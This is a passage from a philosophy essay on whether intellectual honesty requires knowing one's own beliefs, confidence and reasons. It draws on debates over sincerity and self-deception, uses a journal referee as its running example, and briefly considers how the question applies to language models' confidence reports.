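# Whether Intellectual Honesty Requires Knowing One's Own Reasons and Confidence

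## What does the question ask?

Intellectually honest people care about the truth and try to pass it on undistorted. They admit errors, tell others how sure they are, and concede good points to opponents. These acts seem to be reports about oneself as well as about the world. Someone who says she is fairly sure of a claim, for example, tells her listeners something about her own mind. Philosophers disagree about whether she has to know her own mind to do that honestly. The same question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they too produce corrections, confidence percentages and explanations of their answers.

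A journal editor asks an expert referee whether to publish a paper. The referee recommends rejection. She writes that she is "80% sure" the paper is flawed, and gives the statistics as her reason. Some weeks later she rechecks the statistics, finds nothing wrong, and writes to the editor to withdraw the criticism. Most people would call this honest conduct. She gave a verdict, a degree of confidence and a reason, and she admitted it when the reason turned out to be wrong. The question is how much she had to know about herself to do this.

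### Four things the referee might know

She might know four things: that she believes the paper is flawed, how strongly she believes it, what in fact persuaded her, and that she has made a mistake. She can fail to know any one of them while knowing others.

Suppose the editor's form has a box for a percentage. The referee has no doubt that she thinks the paper is flawed, but she has never asked herself how sure she is, and she enters 80 because it seems respectable. A colleague then offers her a bet in which she wins one pound if the paper is flawed and loses two if it is sound. For someone who is 80% sure, that bet gains 40 pence on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). She doesn't want it, though she has nothing against betting. Her real confidence is probably nearer 60%, at which the same bet loses 20 pence on average. So she knows what she believes but is wrong about how strongly she believes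 it. She could also be right that she is 80% sure and still wonder whether that amounts to believing the paper is flawed or only suspecting it.

Now suppose the 80% is accurate, but her real reason is that the paper contradicts her own earlier work. She noticed the statistics afterwards, while looking for something to put in the report. She would have been just as sure if they had had no flaws. She knows what she believes and how strongly, but she is mistaken about why.

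Knowledge of error differs slightly from the rest of the group because it concerns the paper as much as the referee. She has to study the statistics to discover that they are sound. Until then, she may know her belief, its strength and its basis perfectly well and have no idea that she is wrong. Afterwards, she can know that she was wrong without knowing what moved her to object. If her belief never rested on the statistics, she was wrong about her own reasons as well as the paper, and withdrawing the charge corrects only the mistake about the paper. One sign of this would be that her confidence stays at 80% after she withdraws the charge.

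### The terms

Intellectual honesty is a settled disposition to express the truth as one sees it, and not to distort it, out of care for truth. This wording closely follows a definition by the philosopher Nathan King, which *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* (Byerly 2022) examines in detail. A referee with this trait withdraws a false criticism of a paper even when nobody else would have caught it. Because the definition says "as one sees it", she can be wrong about the paper and still be honest. It is much harder to settle whether she can also be wrong about how she sees the paper.

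Sincerity is a property of particular statements, and a statement is sincere when it matches the speaker's state of mind. A referee who privately admires a paper but calls it flawed to hold back a rival is insincere. Philosophers disagree about which state of mind has to match. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) distinguishes several conceptions. On the most common one, the speaker must have the belief that her words express, while on another she must believe that she has it. In most conversation the difference doesn't matter, but it does when the speaker is mistaken about her own mind.

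Truthfulness, in the narrow sense, is saying what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they believe, contrasts it with honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. By these definitions, the referee's complaint about the statistics was not truthful, but it was honest if she believed it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which presents an honesty test for language models, separates honesty from accuracy in the same way, so a model that gets many facts wrong can still be honest.

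The word also has a wider use. Bernard Williams, whose last book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*, divided truthfulness into two virtues, accuracy (care in weighing the evidence) and sincerity (expressing what one believes). The reviewer points out that someone can have both and still say something false. For example, a careful villager might shout that a bear is coming when it is an enemy in a bear suit. The narrow sense is safer for the referee's case because it separates whether she was right about the paper from whether she was honest.

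A second-order belief is a belief about one's own belief. The referee believes that the paper is flawed, and if she also believes that she believes this, she has a second-order belief. Such beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) includes a similar example about trust. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate accepts this on the therapist's judgement, but she actually trusts her mother. If Kate then tells a friend "I distrust my mother", she misdescribes herself without meaning to mislead anyone.

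Confidence is how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers often call it credence. The referee's "80% sure" states that her confidence is 0.8. Her confidence differs from her statement of it, as the bet showed, and she would have some degree of confidence even if she had never had to enter a number on a form.

The basis of a belief is the reason for which a person holds it, as opposed to other reasons she could cite. Bondy and Carter note in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. The referee who reacted to a threat to her own work would be an example if the statistics had really been faulty. People also forget the basis of a belief altogether. In an example from *The Epistemic Basing Relation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people cannot remember how they came to believe that tigers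 are native to Asia, yet they seem perfectly entitled to keep believing it.

A belief can also have causes that are not its basis. The same entry reports a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it is not his reason for holding it. Likewise, a bad night's sleep might make the referee harsher without being one of her reasons for rejecting anything. So evidence that people miss some cause of their judgements is not necessarily evidence that they are wrong about their reasons.

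Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while others have to rely on your face, your words or a medical measurement. Writers on the subject often add that such knowledge is especially secure or, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that each person is better placed than anyone else to know her own mental states. But a way of knowing that only one person has is not necessarily more reliable. The referee might have her own way of finding out why she rejects papers and still be less accurate than a colleague who has watched her reject them for twenty years.

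Introspection is learning about one's own current mental states by some form of self-monitoring, such as noticing a flash of irritation while reading a paper. *Introspection* (2010) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes learning that one is angry by seeing one's face in a mirror, because other people could learn it in the same way. The entry also limits introspection to mental states that are present or only a moment past. So when the referee looks back, weeks later, on why she objected to the statistics, she has to remember, consult her notes, or work out what probably moved her.

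She can also find out what she thinks without inspecting her mind. If the editor asks whether she still believes the paper is flawed, she can consider whether it is flawed. By answering that question, she also answers the editor's. Philosophers call this transparency. Evidence that people are poor at observing their own minds may not undermine this method.

### What sort of requirement?

The claim that honesty "requires" self-knowledge can mean that nobody can be honest without it, or only that it is a skill that helps honest people convey what they think. Byerly argues that skills of self-knowledge are part of a neighboring virtue, intellectual transparency (which, despite the name, is different from the method just described). This virtue is the tendency to share one's perspective faithfully for the sake of other people's understanding. Byerly leaves open whether King's account of honesty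 demands the same skills.

It also matters whether the requirement applies to a single statement or to a person's character. Even a habitual liar can make a sincere statement, but honesty as a virtue is a matter of character. In Christian Miller's account, on which King builds, an honest person reliably avoids distorting the facts, and does so from good motives. Perhaps the referee could honestly write "80% sure" on one occasion while mistaken about her confidence, yet a person who was mistaken about it every time and never checked would lack something that honesty demands. An argument about the single statement therefore does not settle the question about character, or vice versa.

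### What it means to ask this of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it works. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Engineers run it on enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. The engineers do not write the rules it follows. Given "To be or not to", a trained model assigns a high probability to "be". To produce a paragraph, it adds one piece of text, takes the lengthened text as its new input, and repeats. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers turns the model into an assistant.

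As a model turns text into a prediction, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change from layer to layer as the network combines information from different parts of the text. Researchers call these activations the model's internal states, and can record them or alter them and observe the effect on the output.

A model that states its confidence produces words such as "I am 80% sure" piece by piece, as it produces all its other words. The figure might reflect something in the internal states that also governs how the model answers, or it might equally be the kind of figure people tend to write in such a place. The same doubt applies to stated reasons. A model can give an explanation after its answer, or a reasoning trace (step-by-step text) before it, and either may or may not describe what led to the answer. Aoki and colleagues set a strict standard for privileged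 access. The model must be able to get at a fact because its internal states carry the information, and an observer who has only the model's input and output text must be unable to recover that fact reliably. A model that judged its confidence from the hesitant wording of its last answer would not meet this standard, since any reader could do the same.

This discussion assumes that a model has something to be honest about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system assesses to be true. In Millière and Buckner's survey, views on whether models have beliefs range from calling the idea a category error, to treating it as a useful fiction, to holding that models literally believe things.

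Researchers can work without settling this. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use "degree of belief" for a single number between 0 and 1 that an observer infers from some of a model's responses and uses to predict others. They set aside whether that is what belief really is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". Similarly, a model "believes" something here when it has a state that plays the part a belief plays in a person, shaping its answers and choices across many different questions. It "knows" how confident it is when its reports track that state because the state causes them. Neither usage implies that the model has a mind. Both also leave out care for truth, which is part of intellectual honesty, so even if a model met every condition on sincerity and self-knowledge, whether it had the virtue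 would remain an open question.

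## Must a speaker know what she believes to assert it honestly?

Marcus and Schwenkler argue in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge* that nobody can honestly assert something unless she knows that she believes it. They also think that evidence about herself, however good, cannot give her the knowledge she needs. The opposite view is natural, because when the referee writes "the paper is flawed", she is talking about the paper, not about herself. It may therefore seem that she could write this honestly just by believing it, without knowing anything about her own mind.

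Marcus and Schwenkler's opponents hold that people know their own beliefs much as they know other people's, through evidence, but that they have more evidence about their own beliefs or evidence of a more intimate kind. Marcus and Schwenkler find this assumption in philosophers who otherwise disagree. For example, David Armstrong posited a special faculty that brings a person's beliefs to consciousness, while Quassim Cassam holds that people infer their own attitudes. If the assumption is false, honesty could require self-knowledge, and people who are very bad at observing their own minds could still be honest.

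### Following a rule and conforming to it

The argument starts from the rule "Assert that p only if you believe that p", where p stands for any claim. Philosophers more often discuss a stricter rule, that you should assert only what you know. A speaker can break the stricter rule without being dishonest. Hinchman's *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2013) describes Susan, who doesn't know that Andrew's lottery ticket has lost and so, on the stricter rule, should not assert that it has. If she is convinced by the long odds and tells him it has lost, she is irresponsible but not dishonest. She would be dishonest if she told him this while believing that he had won. Marcus and Schwenkler are concerned only with dishonesty, so they use the weaker rule. They allow that it is sometimes right to break it, as when a Nazi at the door asks whether there are Jews in the attic.

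People can conform to a rule without following it. A driver with a broken speedometer may conform to the speed limit by luck. To follow it, she has to keep her speed down because of the limit, which requires some idea of how fast she is going. Marcus and Schwenkler make the same point about the belief rule. An honest speaker follows it, so she must be able to tell whether she believes what she is about to say. Someone who could not tell what she believed might still say only what she believed, but she could not be following the rule.

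Following a rule may not require knowing whether one meets its condition. English speakers say "an apple" and "a pear", and not by accident, yet few ever judge that the next word begins with a vowel sound. Perhaps a speaker's beliefs reliably control what she asserts in the same way, without her needing further beliefs about them. Marcus and Schwenkler would presumably answer that a person chooses to assert something, and that a reliable habit is not enough to count as holding oneself to a standard. Their case that honesty requires more than the habit depends on their examples.

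### Four versions of one man

The examples all concern a man who spent much of his childhood afraid of his father's anger. He believes his childhood was unhappy, but the belief shames him and he has repressed it. When he asks himself whether he was a happy child, he answers that he was. Marcus and Schwenkler tell his story in four ways.

In the Would-Be Liar case, a man's friend tells him about her miserable childhood. To seem sympathetic, he says "I too had an unhappy childhood", which he thinks is false. He does believe it, without realizing it, but he is trying to mislead her. This rules out the idea that an assertion is honest whenever the speaker believes it.

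Even a speaker who correctly believes that he has a belief may be unable to assert it honestly. The Lucky Spiritualist's psychic tells him that he believes his childhood was unhappy. He accepts this purely on her word, and she happens to be right. He can now say honestly, if rashly, that he *believes* he had an unhappy childhood. But Marcus and Schwenkler deny that he can honestly say that he had one, because the psychic has told him nothing about his childhood.

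The Faithful Patient learns that he believes his childhood was unhappy from a highly skilled therapist, a better source than a psychic, who has excellent evidence from the patient's unguarded behavior. He therefore knows that he has this belief. According to Marcus and Schwenkler, this knowledge leaves him no better placed to assert that his childhood was unhappy, so second-order knowledge cannot be what he was missing, at least when it comes from somebody else.

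The Perceptive Introspector works out what he believes without a therapist. He notices that his mind wanders when anyone asks about his childhood. He loves films, but whenever someone invites him to one about a difficult childhood, such as *The 400 Blows*, he finds himself longing to do something else. He infers from these reactions that he must believe his own childhood was unhappy. Nobody else can feel his reluctance, so he has evidence that outside observers lack. But he has still only diagnosed himself, and Marcus and Schwenkler conclude that even private evidence about one's beliefs does not make honest assertion possible. Of the four cases, this one matters most for the value of introspection, because the man's unusual skill at it doesn't help him assert his belief honestly.

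### The elephant in the bathtub

Marcus and Schwenkler explain what the men lack with a pair of characters from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Zoe and Silas each believe that there is an elephant in their own bathtub. Zoe calls the zookeeper because she takes the elephant to be real and wants to do something about it, whereas Silas calls his psychiatrist because he treats his belief as a symptom.

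Honest assertion resembles Zoe's call. A person who says her childhood was unhappy is describing her childhood, and she says it because that is how she sees it. The Faithful Patient is in Silas's position. He can go back to his therapist or ask his relatives what things were like at home, but he cannot yet speak about his childhood from the belief he has learned he holds.

Marcus and Schwenkler conclude that an honest speaker knows what she believes without observing her own mind or relying on other evidence about herself. This knowledge is transparent, like the referee's when she tells the editor what she believes by thinking about the paper. In Gareth Evans's example, someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, and you answer by thinking about armies and alliances.

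Marcus and Schwenkler deny that transparency is a procedure in which a speaker decides whether there will be a war and then concludes that she believes whatever she decided. Her decision would then serve as evidence about her belief, and they have argued that such evidence is not enough. In their view, "will there be a war?" and "do I believe there will be a war?" are not separate questions for someone who knows her own mind in the ordinary way, so she cannot use her answer to one to support her answer to the other. They do not settle how such knowledge is possible. They mention the theory that taking oneself to believe something can amount to believing it, which they find implausible, and the theory that it is in the nature of a belief that its owner knows she has it. A fuller account of transparency would have to choose one of these theories or find another.

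### Is truth enough?

Someone who thinks that self-knowledge rests on evidence can reply that the problem may be the men's lack of proper concern with their childhoods, rather than their source of self-knowledge. On this view, an honest speaker also follows the rule "Assert that p only if p". The Faithful Patient hasn't tried to follow it, since he has made no attempt to find out what his childhood was like.

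Marcus and Schwenkler argue that the rule to assert only what is true raises all the same questions as the rule to assert only what one believes. A liar who is mistaken about the facts may say something true by accident, so an honest speaker must aim at the truth and understand herself to be doing so. A speaker who aims at the truth and misses can still say that she believed what she said. Marcus and Schwenkler infer that following the truth rule is the same as following the belief rule.

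This seems too quick. A speaker who aims at the truth has to know what she intends to do, but that doesn't obviously include knowing that she believes what she is saying. When Zoe picks up the phone, she needs a belief about an elephant and the intention to have someone remove it, and the story makes sense even if she never thinks about her beliefs. She may well say later "at least I believed it", but she could work that out after the call.

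Another reply is that an honest speaker asserts only what seems true to her, and that its seeming true is her evidence that she believes it. Marcus and Schwenkler point out that people assert dozens of things in a conversation without any feeling that they are true, which is a problem for this reply if "seems" refers to a feeling. A philosopher who has a proof that free will is compatible with determinism can honestly assert that conclusion even if it still seems false to her. The philosopher Gregory holds that sincere assertion feels different from insincere assertion, and that this feeling justifies a speaker in thinking that she believes what she has just said. If people learn their beliefs this way, they can hardly need to know them before they speak. But Marcus and Schwenkler's point also applies to Gregory's view, which would leave unexplained the many assertions that come with no particular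 feeling.

"Seems true" might instead mean that the speaker has a compelling justification. Marcus and Schwenkler reject this version because people sometimes believe things they know they cannot justify. Others may criticize them for asserting these beliefs, but not for dishonesty.

That concession limits the argument to what a speaker believes, not why she believes it. Suppose the referee is convinced that the paper is flawed but knows she has no good grounds for thinking so. She can still honestly write that it is flawed. If she adds that the statistics are wrong, she must believe that too, but the argument doesn't imply that she must know whether the statistics persuaded her.

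### Which state of mind has to match?

Philosophers who disagree about sincerity also disagree about the four men. On the most common conception, which John Searle defended, sincerity requires only that the speaker believe what she asserts. All four men are then sincere, including the Would-Be Liar. Eriksson describes a similar case in which Sara wants to sabotage an ice-cream factory whose guards admit only people who love vanilla. Sara likes vanilla but thinks she doesn't, and she says "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy" to get past the guards. By Searle's condition, she is sincere, while Michael, who tells people he likes cherries but is wrong about his own tastes, is insincere.

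Some philosophers accept these verdicts. They would say that Sara's words were sincere even though Sara was being disingenuous. If there are several conceptions of sincerity, they may be applying one of them correctly. But Searle's condition still fails as a test of honesty, because an honest person expresses the truth as she sees it, and Sara is doing the opposite.

In *Sincerity and Expressivism*, Ridge (2006) bases sincerity on what the speaker believes about her own state of mind. She is sincere if she believes that she has the state of mind that she believes her words express. Ridge includes the second "believes" because people can misunderstand their words as well as themselves. In Eriksson's example, Elvis thinks that "sorry" expresses shame. He feels ashamed of having offended Priscilla, though he doesn't regret it, and he says sorry. On Ridge's account, Elvis and Michael are sincere,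 while Sara and the Would-Be Liar are not.

So far, Ridge agrees with Marcus and Schwenkler. They disagree about the Lucky Spiritualist and the Faithful Patient, who both believe that they have the belief they express. Under Ridge's condition, both men are sincere, because the condition requires a belief about oneself, and that belief can come from any source.

Small children are also a problem for a requirement of this kind. Eriksson notes that very young children lack a developed idea of minds, including their own, so they could not be sincere on such an account. He is half inclined to accept this, but a three-year-old who says the dog is outside because she thinks it is doesn't appear to lack anything that sincerity needs. If Marcus and Schwenkler want to count her as honest, they have to say that she can know her own belief without having a concept of belief, and it becomes hard to say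 how this differs from simply having the belief.

Andreas Stokke offers an account of insincerity that doesn't require second-order beliefs. *Lying and Insincerity*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he thinks a speaker is insincere if she makes a claim she consciously believes is false, even if her unconscious beliefs support it. The reviewer connects this to responsibility, since people can answer for the beliefs and motives they are aware of. On this account, Sara and the Would-Be Liar are insincere, and so is the Faithful Patient, as long as he still consciously thinks that his childhood was happy. Stokke therefore reaches much the same verdicts as Marcus and Schwenkler, but he considers what the patient consciously thinks about his childhood rather than what he knows about his beliefs.

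Whether Stokke's account avoids requiring self-knowledge depends on what makes a belief conscious. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, discusses David Rosenthal's theory that a thought is conscious when the person who has it also has a thought about it. If Rosenthal is right, Stokke's account requires second-order thoughts after all, though it would not under other theories of consciousness.

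Unnsteinsson takes the opposite view from Stokke and argues that unconscious beliefs can settle whether someone is sincere. He imagines choosing a birthday present for a friend, Peg, and saying "A golden bathtub would be nice". He firmly believes that Peg should have one, but golden bathtubs are vulgar and he would be ashamed to see himself as someone who believes this, so he tells himself that he is only floating an idea. His assistant, whose job is to buy the present, would be wrong to come back with a gold chaise longue. Unnsteinsson concludes that the hidden belief determines what he meant, and that his sincerity depends on it too.

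Unnsteinsson then introduces Gunnvör, an Icelander who treats the rocks where elves supposedly live with great care but scoffs at the suggestion that she believes in elves. She wants to go dancing at The Tipsy Elf, which admits only believers. Intending to lie, she tells the gatekeeper that she believes in elves. He thinks that it may be indeterminate whether she was sincere, but that she may have been sincere without intending to be.

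He derives this from two theories of what makes an utterance mean what it does, not from intuitions about the stories, so anyone who rejects both theories can resist it. The bathtub argument is also narrow, because it needs a sentence that suits either attitude and a speaker who isn't trying to deceive, and Gunnvör is trying to deceive. Even if her words were sincere by accident, a gatekeeper who learned the whole story would have good reason not to trust her next time. Marcus and Schwenkler can accept that her words matched her belief, since they said the same of the Would-Be Liar, and still deny that she spoke honestly.

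Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, give a reason to doubt that a definition of sincerity can settle the question. They argue that the simple account, on which a speaker is insincere if and only if she doesn't believe what she asserts, has counterexamples. They argue that the proposed replacements fail too, including the views that an insincere speaker doesn't express a belief she has, that she doesn't believe that she believes what she says, and that she doesn't assent to it. If they are right, the dispute between Searle and Ridge may have no winner, and it is better to ask what listeners want from an honest speaker.

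### What the listener gets

Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, questions the common view that sincerity matters because it gives listeners access to the speaker's mind. He cites Plotinus, who imagined souls in heaven that could see each other's thoughts and had no need of speech. If access were the point of sincerity, mind-reading would be an improvement, but Moran thinks something would be lost. When a friend has hurt you, her face may show beyond doubt that she is sorry, and you may still want her to say so, because by saying it she acknowledges her remorse to you.

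On Moran's account, a person who tells you that the bridge is closed offers you her word as a reason to believe it. She takes responsibility for the claim, and you can ask her what she means or how she knows. If you merely notice from her behavior that she thinks the bridge is closed, you have to decide for yourself how much weight to give her belief, and she might not even know that she has it. The speaker's awareness of her belief matters, for Moran, because nobody can take responsibility for a belief she doesn't know she has.

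The rule "assert only what you believe" does not govern every assertion. Moran describes a student who outlines the causes of the American Civil War as his lecturer presented them, although he is unconvinced. The examiner wants to know whether he has understood the lectures, and he misleads nobody. The rule is therefore best understood as covering cases in which someone is relying on the speaker's word.

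Moran says that a sincere speaker presents herself as she takes herself to be. A man who has repressed the belief that he is a coward, and who calls himself one for reasons of his own, is therefore insincere. This agrees with the verdict on the Would-Be Liar. The Faithful Patient is harder to classify. He takes himself to believe that his childhood was unhappy, so by Moran's formula he is sincere when he says that it was. Yet he is in no position to answer for what he says, because if a friend asked what was so bad about his childhood, he could only repeat what his therapist told him about his mind.

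A speaker can answer for a claim without justifying it. She must respond when someone asks for her grounds, but her response can be "I can't tell you why, but I'm convinced." The listener is then free to discount what she said. Moran's idea of responsibility is therefore compatible with Marcus and Schwenkler's concession that people can honestly assert what they cannot justify.

### Is the Faithful Patient dishonest?

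Much depends on what the Patient thinks as he speaks. Suppose a friend is deciding whether to leave her son with the Patient's father for a weekend. She asks the Patient what it was like to grow up with his father, and he says, "I had an unhappy childhood."

He may still think, when he considers the matter, that his childhood was happy. In that case he is telling his friend something he takes to be false, and she could fairly complain of dishonesty even if the warning helped her. Marcus and Schwenkler reach the verdict they want, but Stokke reaches it more simply, because the man's conscious view of his childhood contradicts his words.

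Alternatively, the diagnosis may have changed the Patient's mind. He may reason that people seldom hide from themselves a misery that never happened, so his childhood was probably unhappy. He would then have a view about his childhood and could honestly express it. Marcus and Schwenkler say that evidence that someone believes something is not usually evidence that it is true, but they make an exception when there is a special reason to trust the belief. A belief about one's own childhood seems to fit that exception, which makes the Patient an awkward example for them. Silas is a clearer example, because his belief in the elephant gives him no reason to think that it is there.

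Or he may have no view of his own. The therapist told him something about his mind, and he repeats it as a fact about his childhood, without meaning to mislead anyone. It seems harsh to call this dishonest. He has no evidence about his childhood, so one might say only that his claim is unwarranted.

If the Patient's assertion is honest but unwarranted, the argument against evidence fails. He would have followed the belief rule using knowledge he got from his therapist, and a speaker could learn what she believes by any means. The claim that she must have *some* grasp of her belief would still stand, and honesty would demand about as much self-knowledge as Ridge's condition requires.

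It is more plausible that he isn't being honest, though he isn't lying either. His friend thinks he is telling her how he sees his childhood, but he isn't. He could easily correct her by saying "my therapist thinks I believe it was unhappy". Ridge distinguishes insincerity from a mere lack of sincerity, and a similar distinction applies here. This is also consistent with Marcus and Schwenkler's view, since they claim only that his assertion would not be honest.

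This supports them against anyone who thinks that evidence about one's own beliefs is enough. It doesn't yet show that he lacks a special kind of self-knowledge, because he also lacks something simpler, the judgement that his childhood was unhappy. Zoe has made the corresponding judgement about her elephant. To draw a conclusion about self-knowledge, one has to show that a person who makes a judgement thereby knows what she believes.

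In *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, Marcus goes beyond the claim that honest assertion requires knowing what one believes, and argues that everyone who believes something knows that she believes it. According to Marcus, a person believes something only if she can assert it honestly. She can do that only if she can avow the belief (declare it as her own), and she can avow it only if she knows she has it. Leite objects that patients in therapy often have beliefs they cannot avow. Marcus replies that they have the ability but something is blocking it, just as a fragile glass would still be fragile if God stood ready to hold it together whenever it fell.

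On this view, the man with the unhappy childhood knew what he believed all along but could not bring it to mind. That makes the Would-Be Liar a different sort of example, because the man has the knowledge and still fails to speak honestly. He does not have the belief in mind, which for Marcus would require judging here and now that it is true. So whether he speaks honestly again depends on his judgement about his childhood.

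The stronger claim is also limited to what Marcus calls "belief", a state that leaves no room for doubt and so excludes hunches, suspicions and educated guesses. A referee who is 80% sure that a paper is flawed does not believe it in this sense, so the argument does not establish whether she has to know how sure she is. Where the argument does apply, it implies that liars know what they believe just as honest people do. Marcus even accepts that someone can know that he holds a repressed belief and deny it when asked without lying.

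## Is being wrong about one's own mind a failure of honesty?

Suppose the referee thinks carefully about how sure she is and settles on 80%, but the bets she would accept show she is nearer 60% sure. If she makes this mistake in every report for twenty years, editors will have given her opinions more weight than she gave them herself, even though she never tried to mislead anyone.

### How she sees the facts, and how she thinks she sees them

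Christian Miller describes an honest person as someone who reliably avoids distorting the facts "as the agent sees them", and Nathan King's definition of intellectual honesty specifies that the distortion must be intentional. Miller also means intentional distortion, though Byerly explains that Miller uses "intentional" loosely. For Miller, someone can intentionally distort the facts without having a plan, and even without being aware of it, as long as something in her favors presenting things one way while she takes them to be another. Nothing in the careful referee favors presenting 60 as 80, so neither Miller nor King would call her dishonest.

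It doesn't follow that the referee has the virtue. Byerly points out that Miller and King never distinguish how a person sees the facts from how she thinks she sees them. The referee has failed if honesty requires her to be faithful to her actual view, which is that the paper is 60% likely to be flawed, but she has succeeded if it only requires her to be faithful to the view she thinks she has.

The same choice comes up with other virtues. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) mention kindness, which some theorists define as a disposition to help people in need and others as a disposition to help people who *seem* to be in need. Someone who constantly misjudges who needs help is kind only on the second definition. Everyone in the debate about honesty already allows for similar mistakes, since they agree that an honest person may be wrong about the world. They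 still have to decide whether she may also be wrong about her own mind.

One reason not to count being wrong about one's own mind as a failure of honesty is that it is still just a mistake. But it affects listeners differently from a mistake about the subject under discussion. Suppose a referee is wrong about a paper but right that she is only 60% sure. The editor then knows how far to rely on her and can ask for a second opinion. If she is also wrong about her confidence, he loses that protection.

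Byerly looks for an answer in what Miller and King say elsewhere and doesn't find one. Both hold that an honest person avoids deceiving herself, if self-deception is possible. But they treat self-deception as intentional, and people can misunderstand their own views just because they are bad at working them out. Miller also requires practical wisdom, which includes deliberating well about how to achieve one's aims, so perhaps someone who aims not to mislead people would need to know her own mind. Byerly raises a similar possibility about communication, using the example of a student who says nothing in class without realizing that his silence suggests he has done the reading. He asks whether deliberating well requires finding the best means available or only choosing well among the means one is aware of. If the second is enough, a referee who has no idea that people can misjudge their own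 confidence may still have deliberated well.

Intellectual transparency, the neighboring virtue of sharing one's perspective faithfully, does require skill at self-knowledge. Byerly counts intuitions, experiences, arguments and standards of evidence as part of a perspective, as well as beliefs. Some of this is easy to get wrong. For example, a person can mistake a reply to an argument against a claim for an argument in the claim's favor. A referee who has found a hole in a paper's reasoning may report that its conclusion is false, when she only has reason to think that the author hasn't proved it.

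Byerly thinks that many philosophers who work on intellectual virtues would, on reflection, build the same skills into intellectual honesty. They usually regard these virtues as excellences that consist partly of skills, and someone who keeps misdescribing her own view doesn't seem excellent at conveying it. Transparency would then differ from honesty only in that a transparent person shares more than duty requires and a wider range of things. If going beyond duty makes someone *more* honest, transparency is an exceptional degree of honesty. If it doesn't, transparency is a separate virtue, and Byerly argues that it is the more basic one. The referee's best reason for not misstating her view is that she cares about the editor's understanding, which is the motive behind transparency. Honesty would then be a special case of transparency, much as magnificence is a special case of generosity.

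On either arrangement, a person who is chronically wrong about her own mind falls short of intellectual honesty, which is a milder criticism than calling her dishonest. The referee is much like a doctor with poor diagnostic skills, who falls short of excellence in medicine without being a fraud. Byerly's argument also doesn't imply that the skill the referee lacks is introspection. She can find out whether she has refuted the paper's conclusion or only its argument by rereading the paper and thinking about her objection. It is harder to see how thinking about the paper would tell her whether she is 60% or 80% sure, or whether professional jealousy made her look for a flaw.

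### Self-deception

If people deceive themselves the way they deceive each other, then self-deception is a failure of honesty on both Miller's and King's accounts. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of William, who has convinced himself that he will be the next Marcel Proust. If he is deceiving himself this way, he must believe that he won't be, and must set out to make himself believe that he will. It is hard to see how the plan could work if he knows about it, or how he could hold two beliefs that obviously conflict.

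Donald Davidson answers that a mind can be imperfectly integrated, so William can hold the two beliefs without ever putting them together. On this view, William intentionally misrepresents to himself how he sees the facts.

Alfred Mele thinks that ordinary self-deception involves neither an intention to deceive oneself nor contradictory beliefs. In his example, a student called Sid is in love with his classmate Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Because Sid wants her to love him, he interprets her refusal as playing hard to get, and he never concludes that she isn't interested. So when he tells his friends that Roz likes him, he isn't distorting the facts as he sees them. By Miller's definition, he is honest with his friends, and it is hard to call him dishonest even with himself.

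Some critics reply that Mele has described wishful thinking rather than self-deception. José Luis Bermúdez objects that desires alone can't explain why people deceive themselves into believing some things that would suit them and not others. The dispute affects whether much of what people call self-deception is dishonest on these definitions.

Sid is wrong about somebody else's mind, but people can be wrong about their own minds in the same two ways. The referee whose real reason for rejecting the paper is that it contradicts her earlier work could be wrong in either way. In a version that fits Davidson's account, she recognizes her resentment, can't bear it, and persuades herself that the statistics convinced her. In a version that fits Mele's, she wants to be fair-minded, so she remembers the hour she spent on the statistics and mistakes her irritation for impatience with sloppy methods.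 This second referee never knows her real reason, so she can't be hiding it. Only the first referee is dishonest by Miller's definition, though both would write the same report.

The second referee still seems worse than someone who makes an innocent mistake, and part of Mele's theory may explain why. He holds that people demand less evidence for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would be worse for them than wrongly accepting it. If a CIA agent is accused of treason, his parents will accept his innocence on thin evidence, because doubting him wrongly would be agonizing. His colleagues need more, because trusting him wrongly could put them in danger. The referee is like the parents. Wrongly concluding that she had been petty would hurt her, so she needs little evidence to conclude that she was fair. But if she is mistaken, the paper's author suffers for it.

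The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made a complaint of this kind. He thought partiality toward oneself could lead a man into cruelty and injustice without his really being aware of it. His complaint is about the harm such people do, and one could accept it while denying that they are dishonest. However, King's definition also includes a motive. If the referee's wish to think well of herself regularly outweighs her interest in why she rejects papers, she doesn't care about the truth as much as an intellectually honest person should, even if she never intentionally distorts anything. King names humility and vigilance as virtues that help people resist self-deception, and Byerly suggests that correcting it may belong to those virtues rather than to honesty.

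### When carelessness is culpable

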